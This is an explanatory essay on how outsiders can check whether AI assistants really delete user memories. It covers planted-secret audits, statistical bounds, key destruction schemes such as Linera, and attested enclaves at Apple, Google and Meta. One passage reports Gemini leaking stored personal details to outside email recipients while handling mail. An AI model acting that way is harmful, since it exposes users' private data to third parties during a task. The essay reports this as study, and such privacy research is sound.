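The researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, along with everything derived from it. The agent's own search then returned twenty messages for the deletion request, and a language model chose ten of them to delete as well. Ten deletions would always have been enough, because deleting the right five messages or fewer makes any of the secrets impossible to infer.

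They then tested the same model in two ways. Native recovery is the share of secrets it could identify through the agent's normal search. Residual recovery is the share it could identify when the researchers handed it every surviving entry that came from the marked messages. Each test was a four-option question that the model could decline, and it had to answer correctly under two different orders of the options. The researchers covered five memory designs and four models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiMo-V2.5). Residual recovery after the model-guided deletion ranged from 39 to 76 per cent. The results with DeepSeek were:

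| Memory design | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Turn RAG (searches single messages) | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| Session RAG (searches whole sessions) | 9.9% | 56.8% |
| MemoryBank (messages and daily summaries) | 15.8% | 71.7% |
| Nemori (rewritten narratives) | 30.0% | 52.4% |
| LightMem (merged summaries) | 23.0% | 41.9% |

An auditor with query access sees only the middle column. With Turn RAG, that auditor would miss at least three quarters of the secrets that the model could still work out from the store. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the search. Entries that are hard to find survive the clean-up, and the search misses them again when later questions are asked. They could still be retrieved with a different query or after an upgrade to the search software.

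The percentages depend on how the researchers built the test. They wrote the secrets so that other messages would imply them, and assembled the deletion procedures from existing search components instead of using any product's delete function. Whether an operator should have to delete such indirect evidence is also debatable. But the difference between the two columns shows that an agent's failure to answer is weak evidence that the information is gone.

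An agent may also find a memory and decline to reveal it. When GPT-5.6-Luna had the whole conversation in its prompt, it withheld facts it had been asked to forget in about 27 per cent of direct questions. This fell to about 10 per cent when Xie and colleagues told it to disregard earlier deletion requests. The facts were in the prompt both times, so the wording of the question affected whether the model revealed them.

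A deleted exchange can still influence an agent that doesn't disclose it. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) excluded a chosen exchange from the internal data that Gemma 3, an open model, had computed from a conversation. The edited model disclosed fewer deleted answers than one that had only been told to forget. But a statistical comparison of many sampled answers could still distinguish some edited memories from memories that had never contained the exchange. The exchange may already have influenced later parts of the conversation. Such a comparison requires a version of the agent rebuilt without the exchange, which an outside auditor can't produce by asking questions.

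### What zero recoveries in 200 trials allow

Suppose an auditor tests 200 deleted secrets and recovers none. If each has the same probability p of coming back, and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes a clean result only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5 per cent.

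If no trial recovers a secret, the upper 95 per cent limit on the true recovery rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For an operator that handles a million deletions a year, a true rate of 1.5 per cent would mean 15,000 recoverable secrets. Reducing the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials with no recoveries. Saleh and colleagues give an upper limit of 7.1 per cent for zero recoveries in 50 trials, while the approximation gives 6 per cent. Their figure is higher because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5 per cent for the upper end.

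For 200 trials, the auditor needs 200 separate secrets, preferably in separate accounts. Further questions of the same kind about one secret added almost nothing in *AfterDeleteBench*. Across all its questioning strategies, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question and none came after the second. Questions within one dialogue are not independent either, so Xie and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole dialogues.

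The limit also applies only to the kinds of secret and question in the test. It bounds how often those questions recover a secret, but secrets may survive much more often than that. If s is the share of surviving secrets that the questions expose, the limit on survival is 1.5 per cent divided by s. In the Turn RAG row of the table, s is roughly 10.3/44.3, or 23 per cent, which raises the limit to about 6.4 per cent. For a hidden copy on an unplugged drive, s is zero, so no number of clean trials would set a limit on survival.

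Refuting a deletion claim takes far fewer trials. If a system gave up deleted secrets at the 64 per cent rate seen with Qwen, testing three secrets would give a 95 per cent chance of recovering at least one. If it gave them up only 5 per cent of the time, the same chance would require testing 59. Behavioural testing is therefore an easy way to catch careless operators.

Whether a recovery disproves the operator's claim depends on what the operator said was deleted. In the experiment with Qwen, the recovered secrets would disprove a claim that everything derived from the message was gone, but not a claim about the message alone. A recovery also doesn't show where the surviving copy is. The secrets could have come from a summary, an old transcript or, if the operator trained on the conversation, the model's weights.

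### What an outside auditor would need

The strongest version of the test uses planted secrets, which the auditor invents and gives to the agent before the deletion. Because the auditor chooses them at random, a correct answer is very unlikely to be a guess, and nobody else can have repeated them. To test a 30-day rule, the auditor could open three groups of ordinary accounts:

1. Accounts that receive a code on day 0 and answer questions about it on day 29. These show whether the assistant remembers such codes in the first place.
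2. Accounts that receive a code on day 0 and face no questions until day 31. These test the deletion.
3. Accounts that never receive a code and answer the same questions on day 31. These show how often the assistant guesses correctly.

The first two groups have to be separate because a question on day 29 may create a new memory that lasts another 30 days. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no equivalent of the first group, so they could not measure how much of the normally retrievable information remained after deletion.

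In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) showed that outsiders can run this kind of audit on commercial products. In June and July 2026 they held about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They posed as two invented users with unusual personal details, so that a correct answer would point to the account's memory rather than general knowledge. After they used the products' controls to delete everything, all five assistants still disclosed some of the details, including some about health and self-harm. The list of memories that users could see also omitted, on average, about 20 per cent of what the assistants had stored, so an auditor who checked only that list would have missed those memories.

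The test result can depend on which deletion the auditor requests. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that removing an entry from ChatGPT's memory summary does not guarantee its removal from the chat history. In Gemini, a user can delete a single message, but the assistant's later replies may still contain the information. An auditor should therefore record exactly which control was used. Otherwise, recovering the information may show only that the user chose the wrong control.

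Questions alone may also miss memories that show up in the agent's actions. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini handle email, it leaked stored personal details to outside recipients at a rate of 31.9 per cent. An auditor could ask Alice's assistant to write instructions for a visiting plumber and check whether they include the code. The same method could test a reset intended to stop an agent from learning after release. The auditor would teach the agent an invented procedure, such as an odd way of naming files, and check whether it still followed the procedure after the reset. The benchmarks described here test facts from conversations and do not cover acquired skills.

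A cheating operator will try to recognise the auditor's accounts and delete memory properly only for those. The accounts should therefore resemble those of ordinary customers, and the operator should not know which ones they are. Running many such accounts is difficult because commercial services try to block automated use. A regulator could require operators to allow unidentified test accounts, although an operator might still recognise them from their behaviour.

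Measuring residual recovery requires more than query access. The auditor would have to list and search the stored entries and work on a copy of the store, which only the operator can provide. The test then loses its main practical advantage, and the auditor must again trust that the operator has handed over the whole store.

The auditor also has to plant the secrets before the deletion. One who arrives only on day 31 can ask only about secrets that real users have already shared. With Alice's permission, the auditor could open her account and ask for the door code, but would have no record of whether the assistant had ever remembered it.

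## The view that destroying encryption keys settles the matter

Questioning Alice's assistant reveals nothing about last month's backup, because the assistant never reads it. Cryptographic erasure makes such copies unreadable without anyone having to find them. The operator encrypts each memory before storing it, so the database and the backups contain only ciphertext. On day 30 the operator destroys the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Once the last copy of the key is gone, no copy of the ciphertext can be read.

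Destroying the keys suits an operator that is honest when it destroys them but is later breached or ordered to disclose data. Someone who steals the server afterward gets only ciphertext, and no court can make the operator hand over a key that no longer exists.

### The origin of the idea in backup tapes

Boneh and Lipton (1996), in *A Revocable Backup System*, proposed the method for backup tapes. Many sites copied their whole file system to tape every month and kept the tapes indefinitely, so copies of a file remained on tape after a user deleted it. Staff could mount the tapes one by one and erase the file, but this was slow and they might miss a tape. In their system, the software encrypts the file with a random key as it writes it to tape, and keeps the keys for all such files in a single file on disk. When the user revokes the file, the software erases its key, and nobody, including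 the user, can read the tape copies again.

The system can also make tape copies expire. The software gives each file a new key at set intervals and keeps a limited number of old ones. With monthly keys and a limit of 12, each new key replaces one that is about a year old, and the tape copies encrypted with the old key become unreadable. For a 30-day rule, an operator could use daily keys and keep 30 of them.

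The keys need a backup too, because losing them in a disk crash would make every tape useless. But if the software copied the key file to tape in readable form, anyone with an old tape could recover an erased key. Boneh and Lipton's software therefore encrypts the key file with a new master key at each backup and never writes the master key to tape. As a result, a revoked file becomes unrecoverable only at the next backup, up to 24 hours later at a site with daily backups. Someone must also keep the latest master key safe and destroy the previous one.

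*Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996) records an objection from Tim May, a contributor to the cypherpunks mailing list, that "keys = data", so the method only moves the problem from one set of data to another. He expected many internet providers to keep backups of the disk with the keys. The method still helps, because one small file is easier to control than many backup tapes, but somebody must still destroy that file completely. In *File System Design with Assured Delete*, Perlman also found it difficult to keep keys safe for a time and then reliably destroy every copy. Her design gives the task to a minimally trusted third party, which she calls an "ephemerizer".

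### The conditions that NIST sets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on clearing storage devices. The current revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), dates from September 2025. In the public draft of that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard advised organisations to consider cryptographic erasure when:

- the device has only ever stored the data in encrypted form, including any virtual copies;
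- the organisation knows where the device keeps the keys and can erase those locations;
- it erases every copy of the keys;
- it can also erase any wrapping keys, which encrypt the other keys;
- it can clearly identify and use the device's erase commands.

They advised against the method if encryption was switched on after sensitive data had reached the device, or if nobody knows whether that happened. They also urged caution when copies of the keys exist elsewhere, such as in a backup or with an escrow service. According to NIST (2025), the final version covers more types of key, refers to an international standard for erasing them, and clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the device. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, reports in its summary that the final version also calls for encryption of at least 128-bit strength and a detailed record of each erasure.

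If the operator of Alice's assistant encrypts her message only when she asks for its deletion, it does not meet the condition about prior encryption, because earlier backups would contain the message in readable form. The condition about copies of the keys is hard to meet in software. The draft notes that software encryption products typically store keys in the file system, where other programs can reach them. It recommends a second method of erasure unless the organisation is confident that it has destroyed every copy of the keys. For cloud storage, however, cryptographic erasure may be the only practical choice, because the customer has no access to the physical disks.

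Deleting one user's memories also means erasing part of a device. The draft allows this when different data have different keys, but calls erasing the whole device preferable, because users or software may have moved data outside the area that a key protects. This happens constantly in agent memory, because the model copies information from old memories into new ones.

### One key per memory, or one per period

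The simplest way to delete memories individually is to give each its own key. When Alice asks the assistant to forget her message, the operator destroys that message's key, and the message becomes unreadable in the live database and in every backup. But the summary, the fact and the profile entry may all contain the door code, and the operator still holds their separate keys.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) proposed giving each user a series of numbered periods, or epochs, each with its own key, mainly to protect embeddings that stay on disk after software has marked them as deleted. When the user requests a deletion, the software encrypts the stored embeddings with the current key, creates a new key for later entries, and discards the old one. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and a program that had recovered text from the unencrypted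 embeddings recovered nothing afterwards. Chakraborttii and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings copied before the change of key remain readable. The NIST draft warns about this situation, in which sensitive data is stored before it is encrypted.

The scheme also produces a signed record, described as a cryptographic proof of the deletion. The software hashes the user's identifier, the old and new epoch numbers and the time, then signs the hash with the operator's private key. An auditor who checks the signature learns that the operator declared a move from, say, epoch 4 to epoch 5 at a stated time. The hash covers neither the old key nor the embeddings, so, as with any deletion receipt, an operator that had kept the key for epoch 4 could produce the same record.

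Chakraborttii and colleagues claim security only if the old key is permanently destroyed. They warn that the ordinary delete command in SQLite, a widely used database, can leave a key recoverable from unused parts of the file. They recommend keeping keys in isolated hardware or using software that overwrites a key before deleting it. May's objection applies almost literally here, because deleted keys can survive in the same way as deleted data.

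Even if key destruction works perfectly, epochs group memories by time, regardless of which memory was derived from which. Suppose epochs last a week. Alice's message, the summary and the fact belong to the first epoch, and the profile entry of day 7 belongs to the second. Destroying the first key leaves the profile entry readable and also destroys everything else the assistant stored that week. Ameur and colleagues tested a variant in which the operator first re-encrypts the epoch's other memories with a new key. This destroys only Alice's message, so the summary, the fact and the profile entry derived from it all survive.

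A complete reset avoids this difficulty because the operator does not need to keep any of the agent's memory. If one key protects everything the agent remembers, destroying that key makes the source records and derived memories unreadable at once.

### How Linera makes the keys follow the lineage

Ameur and colleagues built Linera, a system that erases a message and everything derived from it by changing one secret. It has three parts: a secret from which the software can remove a single key, a way to calculate each memory's key from its parents' keys, and a rule for deciding what the parents are.

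The secret belongs to a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function F combines a secret S with an input and gives an output that looks random to anyone without S. Linera assigns each memory a random tag t and uses F(S, t) to make that memory's key, so the system can store one secret instead of millions of keys. "Puncturing" replaces S with a new secret that gives the same output for every tag except one, and reveals nothing about the output for that tag.

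A tree of hashes makes this possible. The secret starts as a random value, or seed, at the top. Hashing a seed with a 0 gives the seed of its left branch, and hashing it with a 1 gives that of its right branch. With three-bit tags the tree ends in eight leaves, one for each tag. If Alice's message has the tag 010, the software punctures the secret like this:

1. It follows the path from the top to 010 and calculates the seeds that branch off along the way, which are those at 1, 00 and 011.
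2. It saves these three seeds.
3. It erases the seed at the top, along with any copies of the seeds at 0, 01 and 010.

The seed at 1 still yields the leaves from 100 to 111, and the seed at 00 yields 000 and 001. With 011, that makes seven of the eight leaves. Nobody can calculate 010 from the saved seeds, because that would require running the hash function backwards.

Linera uses 32-bit tags, so each deletion adds at most 32 seeds, or a little over a kilobyte. After 100 deletions the secret took up about 95 kilobytes. The software can shrink it back to a single seed by re-encrypting the surviving memories, which took about a minute for a million memories.

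A source record's key is simply F(S, t). The key of a derived memory also depends on its parents' keys. If memory 1 is Alice's message, memory 2 the summary, memory 3 the fact and memory 4 the profile entry, then:

k₁ = F(S, t₁)

k₂ = H(k₁, F(S, t₂))

k₃ = H(k₁, F(S, t₃))

k₄ = H(k₂, F(S, t₄))

Here H is a function that mixes several secrets into one key. (The day's other messages would also contribute to k₂ and k₃.) Once the operator punctures S at t₁, nobody can calculate k₁. Nobody can calculate k₂ or k₃ without k₁, or k₄ without k₂, so all four memories become unreadable, including backup copies. Each derived key also has its own F(S, t) term, so the operator can erase a mistaken fact and anything derived from it while keeping the message it came from. Linera stores embeddings in encrypted groups and makes each group's key from the keys of all its members, so old copies of a group become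 unreadable too.

All of this depends on recording the right parents. Under what Ameur and colleagues call the sound rule, a memory's parents are everything the model was given when it wrote the memory: the new messages, the recent ones and any older memories in the prompt. The software doesn't have to determine which of these the model used. If neither Alice's message nor anything derived from it was in the prompt, the model cannot have taken the code from that message. The rule fails if a tool gives the model stored memories without the software detecting it. An alternative that uses fewer resources, the attributed rule, counts only the three items in the prompt whose embeddings are most similar to the new memory's.

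Ameur and colleagues prove that an attacker who later obtains all the storage and the current secret learns essentially nothing about the erased content, if the encryption and hash functions are secure. Even 2⁶⁴ guesses at hidden seeds and keys would give the attacker an advantage of less than 2⁻¹⁵⁵.

### An attack on planted secrets

To compare Linera with other methods, Ameur and colleagues used LoCoMo, a public benchmark of ten very long conversations between two people. They inserted 71 messages that each contained a random five-digit number and an invented word, such as a door code and a building manager's name. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then wrote the agent's memory. For each session, it read the conversation and up to three similar older memories, then produced a summary and up to eight facts.

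The researchers then deleted the 71 messages and acted as an attacker who had every file and the current keys. They searched all readable records and the raw bytes on disk for the exact secret. They also used the embeddings to try to pick out the right sentence from 99 decoys, and looked for derived memories that still mentioned the secret's topic. The table shows how many secrets they recovered by at least one of these methods. For the second column, the model wrote its memories from four messages at a time and saw no older memories.

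| Method of deletion | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| One key per memory, or per epoch | 67 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 13 of 71 | 0 of 71 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

"Recovered" here includes cases where the attacker learned less than the exact secret. With separate keys, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 of the 67 cases. The 13 failures of the attributed rule revealed only the topic, for example that the user had mentioned a door code. The difference between those 60 cases and these 13 matters a great deal to Alice, but a topic such as a medical diagnosis can itself be the secret.

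The zeros under the sound rule follow from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works and shows how much the other methods leave behind. Those methods were at a disadvantage because they erased only the requested message. An operator with separate keys and a full lineage record could look up the derived memories and destroy their keys as well. That operator would have to find every derived memory each time, whereas Linera's operator has to make only one change. All the models in the experiments had 7 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model might copy secrets more or less often, which would change the results for the other methods but not for Linera.

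### How much else is lost

The sound rule also erases many memories that never contained the secret, because a model often sees a message without using it. Suppose the model had f source records in view when it wrote a memory, counting those it saw indirectly through older summaries. If users delete a random fraction p of all source records, each record survives with probability 1 − p. The memory survives only if all f of them do:

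probability of survival ≈ (1 − p)^f

When the model wrote from four messages at a time, the average f was 3.8. If users delete 1 per cent of messages, about 3.7 per cent of derived memories are lost, because 0.99^3.8 is about 0.963. When the model wrote from whole sessions and older summaries, the average f was 181.5. The same rate of deletion then loses about 84 per cent of derived memories, because 0.99^181.5 is about 0.16.

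This second figure is too high because f varies widely between memories. For example, f values of 1 and 362 also average 181.5, but two memories with those values have a 1 and 97 per cent chance of being lost, an average of 49 per cent. Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to the actual distribution of f and predicted a loss of 77.2 per cent, compared with the 73.0 per cent they measured.

One per cent of a LoCoMo conversation is only about six messages. In an earlier run with a smaller model, deleting a single message erased an average of 58 of the roughly 190 derived memories per conversation. The effect was just as strong in the mem0 software, which showed the model the last ten messages each time. In a test with 60 messages, only 3 of 130 memories survived after the messages containing secrets were deleted.

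The formula assumes random deletions, but a 30-day rule removes the oldest records first. Suppose the assistant writes a memory on day 29 while the summary of day 0 is in its context. Under the sound rule, the new memory descends from Alice's message, so it becomes unreadable on day 30. Linera therefore applies the stricter reading of the 30-day rule, which counts from when Alice spoke. An agent that keeps consulting its old summaries would lose most of its recent memories too.

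Ameur and colleagues tested two remedies. In small-context writing, the model writes memories from a few messages at a time without seeing older memories, which keeps f low. In re-derivation, the model rewrites the lost memories from the surviving messages. The table shows how well the agent then answered questions from its derived memories. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the wording of the agent's answer overlaps with that of the correct answer. It excludes questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted.

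| Share of messages deleted | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| 1%, then re-derivation | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| 10%, then re-derivation | 27.3 | 31.9 |

Either remedy made the losses tolerable, and the small-context agent answered better even before any deletion. Rewriting the 169 affected sessions after the 1 per cent deletion took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. But both remedies have drawbacks that these scores don't measure. A model that processes four messages at a time cannot write a memory that combines information from different weeks, such as a procedure learned over several projects. Re-derivation works only if the operator keeps the original messages, which means storing more personal data than a system that keeps only extracted facts.

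Writing memories from small contexts is also risky without Linera. The model copied the exact secret into a derived memory for 68 of the 71 messages when it worked from four messages at a time, compared with 60 when it worked from whole sessions.

### What an outsider can check

An operator that has hidden a copy of a key can show an auditor the same evidence as one that has destroyed the key. Encryption also makes cheating easier. The operator that copied its whole memory store to a drive on day 29 now needs to hide only Linera's secret, which starts as a single 32-byte seed. The operator can leave the ciphertext in its ordinary backups, where it would not look suspicious.

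Ameur and colleagues write that an operator using Linera can show that "no key exists, anywhere" for the erased memories, and that this holds afterwards even against the operator itself. But their proof assumes an attacker who never sees the secret as it was before the deletion. The operator had that version all along, so the guarantee covers the operator only if it destroyed it.

If the operator hands over its current secret and the stored ciphertext, an auditor can still try to calculate the key to Alice's message. If this fails, the operator has punctured at least this copy of the secret in the right place. Linera leaves the lists of parents unencrypted, so the auditor can also see which derived memories should be unreadable and try to open each one. This would catch a careless operator whose deletion job never ran. However, the current secret also opens every memory Alice wanted to keep,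 so the auditor should use test accounts or get her permission.

To learn more than that, the auditor needs the key to have been in a place where the operator could not copy it. Ameur and colleagues suggest a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. They also suggest a file sealed by a TPM, a security chip built into many computers. The auditor then has to trust the device, and needs good reason to believe several things about it:

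- The device created the secret itself, and nobody can export it or has made a backup.
- It really erases the old version after a deletion.
- It will not accept an old version again. This is a particular concern with a sealed file, which the operator can copy and later put back.
- It decrypts memories internally and does not release their keys. The present version of Linera keeps those keys in the computer's working memory, where a cheating operator could copy the key to Alice's message directly.

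Whether a device can prove such things to an outsider is a question of attestation.

Outside parties could hold the key instead. Boneh and Lipton proposed that commercial servers hold the keys needed to recover the master key, and suggested dividing this role among several servers. If recovery takes any three of five servers, two dishonest ones cannot restore an old key, and the current key survives two crashes. Boneh and Lipton expected the companies running the servers to erase old keys because their business would depend on being trustworthy. An auditor could also hold a share. If recovering the key required both the auditor's share and the operator's, an auditor that erased its share on day 30 would know firsthand that nobody could rebuild the key from the shares. But the operator could have kept a copy of the complete key if it had ever held one in order to use it.

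### What survives the destruction of the keys

Encryption protects a memory only while nobody is using it. Between day 0 and day 30, the software decrypts Alice's door code whenever the assistant needs it. Each time, a cheating operator can save the readable text, and an honest one may save it by accident. When Ameur and colleagues connected Linera to mem0, they found that mem0 also kept raw messages and the history of each memory in a second, unencrypted database. Its delete function wrote the old text of a deleted memory there. They had to keep this history out of permanent storage, because otherwise text such as the door code would have stayed readable on disk even after the keys were destroyed.

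At the moment of deletion, the computer's working memory may contain the key, the decrypted text or both. Linera drops its stored keys for the erased memories, but Ameur and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover what is in working memory at that moment. Chakraborttii and colleagues also concede that anyone with full control of the machine could extract a key before the software discards it. The operator normally has that control.

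The ciphertext remains as well, so the encryption has to stay secure for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Boneh and Lipton recommended longer keys than usual because sites stored their tapes for many years.

Nor does destroying a key change the weights of a model that the operator has already trained on Alice's conversation.

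## The view that attested hardware can show that nothing was kept

An operator that has held the key to Alice's memories cannot prove that it kept no copy. Supporters of attested hardware would therefore never give the operator the key or the readable text. The door code would be readable only inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read. The processor signs a statement identifying the program running there. If that program cannot save the code or send it out, no copy is kept.

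### Why never storing is easier to check than deleting

An auditor confirming a deletion has to account for everything that happened to Alice's code over 30 days, including summaries, backups, logs and any file an administrator exported. The auditor can confirm that a program never stores anything by reading the program and listing the ways data can leave it. This may be hard, but it can be finished, unlike a search for copies.

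Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the design document for the servers behind its AI features, gives examples of how ordinary cloud services end up with unintended copies of user data. A new software version may add routine logging that captures user data. A server that decrypts incoming traffic may record thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. An administrator who backs up a failing machine may copy personal data. Outsiders generally can't check a promise that none of this happens, and the provider often can't enforce it.

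But an auditor has to repeat the inspection for each version of the program. Meta, for example, releases a new base image of its protected servers about once a week, so a thorough auditor would have to compare about 50 versions a year.

The argument also fits some memory limits better than others. It fits a rule that an agent must carry nothing between sessions, because a program that never stores anything complies with it. A 30-day rule allows the agent to remember Alice's code for a month, so the program must store the code and stop using it when the month ends. The auditor then has to check how the program handles stored data over time, which is considerably harder.

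### How a chip vouches for the software it runs

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that even when stored data are encrypted, a cloud provider can read the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others) while it runs. An enclave prevents this by isolating the computation from everything else on the same machine. In the systems described here, the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's main memory, so an administrator with full control of the host computer should see only ciphertext.

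Alice also needs to know that she is dealing with such an enclave and that it runs the right program. Remote attestation provides this evidence. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) sets out the procedure for AMD processors. If Alice's assistant ran on a system of this kind, the following would happen before her phone sent the door code:

1. **Measurement.** When the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the chip hashes its firmware, the core of its operating system and its start-up settings. Each layer of software then checks the hash of the next layer before loading it, up to the assistant itself.
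2. **A new key.** Alice's phone sends a random number. The software in the enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. **Signature.** The security processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the firmware version, and that is tied by hashes to the new public key and the phone's random number. It signs with a key that depends on a secret built into that particular chip.
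4. **Comparison.** The phone traces the signature back to AMD's root key, a copy of which is built into the app. It rejects outdated firmware, and it checks that an outside company has logged the fingerprints of the software and that none of them has been revoked.
5. **Release.** Only if every check succeeds does the phone encrypt the message so that this enclave alone can read it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that a server that holds encryption keys can carry out the same checks. To protect long-term memory, the operator could keep Alice's encrypted memories on an ordinary disk and have the key server release their key only to an enclave running an approved program. A database administrator or a modified version of the assistant would not receive the key.

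### What the signature leaves open

A valid report shows that a genuine chip started software with a known fingerprint, and that this software holds the private key. It doesn't show that the software behaves well. A program that published every message on a website would produce just as valid a report as a program that deleted them all, so somebody has to inspect the program behind the fingerprint.

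The measurement may also miss something that affects the program. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of Meta's system before its launch. The firm found that the enclave loaded some settings after the measurement. A malicious employee could have used them to add code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have verified. The measurement also missed the descriptions of the machine's hardware that the host supplied to the enclave. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the descriptions.

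An agent's memory is an input that the program loads after it starts. Unless the memory is also measured, a new agent and one with six months of saved skills have the same fingerprints if they run the same program. To check whether an agent has been reset, an auditor therefore needs to establish what data the program loaded as well as which program ran.

The program inside the enclave may also be designed to send data out. When an assistant on Meta's system needs current information, it sends a search query in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, and users can see the queries or switch the feature off, but a five-digit code would still fit in a single query. An agent that can write emails, edit calendars or call other companies' software can send data out in many more ways, and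 attestation of the enclave doesn't cover what the recipients keep.

Finally, a report describes one machine at one time. A report from day 31 is not evidence about the server that received Alice's message on day 0, and it doesn't rule out a second copy of the assistant on unprotected machines. In Apple's and Meta's systems, the user's device repeats the checks whenever it connects to a server. An auditor should therefore inspect the app too, to confirm that it refuses servers that fail the checks and doesn't send the same messages elsewhere. WhatsApp users can export a record of their requests and the accompanying attestations, but only if they turned on the feature beforehand.

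### The chips that run the model

Large language models usually run on accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the central processor is of little use if the prompt is exposed on the accelerator. Even if the memory store never leaves the central processor's enclave, whatever the agent retrieves from it goes to the accelerator as part of the prompt.

NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the Hopper generation. In Meta's system, the virtual machine checks a signed report from the H100, a Hopper GPU, and shuts down if the report doesn't match NVIDIA's reference values. If it matches, the virtual machine encrypts the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Meta acknowledges that the H100's memory is not encrypted, and neither are the links between H100s that run a large model together. It considers both hard to tap because of the chip's packaging and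 the speed of the connections. The later Blackwell generation supports encrypted links between GPUs, and NVIDIA reports that Apple's servers in Google's data centres use Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing.

Google runs its models on its own accelerators, called TPUs, and has extended its security hardware to them from the sixth generation onward. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the result as a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", or enclave. The wording implies that the platform is not a standard enclave, and outsiders have to rely more on Google's account of it. Apple's original servers use Apple's own chips, with the same security components as an iPhone.

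These protections keep data confidential but don't record what an accelerator has been used for. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no sealed log of its activity. An auditor could confirm that one GPU runs the approved agent without learning anything about the GPU beside it.

### What three companies promise and what outsiders can inspect

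Apple, Google and Meta run AI services on this principle. All three promise to keep nothing once the work is done, but they differ in how much of that promise an outsider can check.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| When user data should be gone | After the response | After the session | After the session |
| Software open to inspection | Images of every production version | Fingerprints; hired auditors have seen code | Programs, for eligible researchers |
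| Who verifies the attestation | The user's device | Google's own servers | The user's device |

Apple combines several mechanisms. The program deletes a request's data after answering it, and the system periodically recycles the memory areas it used, in case something was left behind. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging. Each server encrypts its data disk with random keys that it never saves and replaces at every restart, so restarting automatically erases the disk cryptographically.

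Apple publishes each software image within 90 days of logging its fingerprint, or sooner if an update replaces it. An auditor who arrived on day 31 might therefore have the fingerprint of the software that handled Alice's message, but not yet the software. The fingerprint still commits Apple to one version, so the auditor could check that version once Apple publishes it. Apple has also released some of the source code and offers rewards for reporting flaws, including ones that cause accidental disclosure, as Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains.

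Meta's main server program has no database, and the part that runs the model keeps no cached data after a request. Meta gives eligible researchers access to the programs, but not to the models or the system prompts (the standing instructions the models receive). According to Meta's white paper, only log entries that match an approved list can leave the enclave, but the software also writes an unfiltered log that stays inside. If the assistant ever wrote the door code to that log, it would presumably remain there until the virtual machine restarted. Meta restarts its machines regularly but does not say how often.

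Google keeps inputs and results only as long as it needs them to answer the user. In 2025 it published the fingerprints of its programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

### What the reviewers found

Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones unfixed. A second firm, NCC Group, also reviewed the system, and heise online's *Writing Help* put the combined total at 49 problems. One serious problem was that attestation reports originally contained no random number from the user's phone, so anyone who broke into a single enclave once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely to pose as a genuine server.

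Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can support private AI features and that the flaws came from how Meta had built and deployed its system. It expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Even with Meta's resources, the system had eight serious flaws shortly before launch, so an auditor should not accept a smaller operator's attestation without an independent review of the whole system.

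NCC Group's review of Google's system addresses the risk of a dishonest operator more directly. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 days of work, which did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD enclave platform. The most notable flaws, such as timing differences that might reveal who had sent a request, were low risk. The reviewers judged that users were well protected against rogue employees and that outsiders were unlikely to get at users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

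This is because Google's own system, rather than the user's phone, checks the server's attestation. The phone trusts a public key, and Google's key store uses the matching private key only for servers authorised by Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime is supposed to authorise a server only after verifying its attestation. If Google instructed it to authorise a modified server that forwarded a copy of each message, the phone would not detect the change. Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip can always build in a way to extract the data. Cryptographic methods that compute on hidden data would avoid the problem in theory, but they are far too slow for modern AI.

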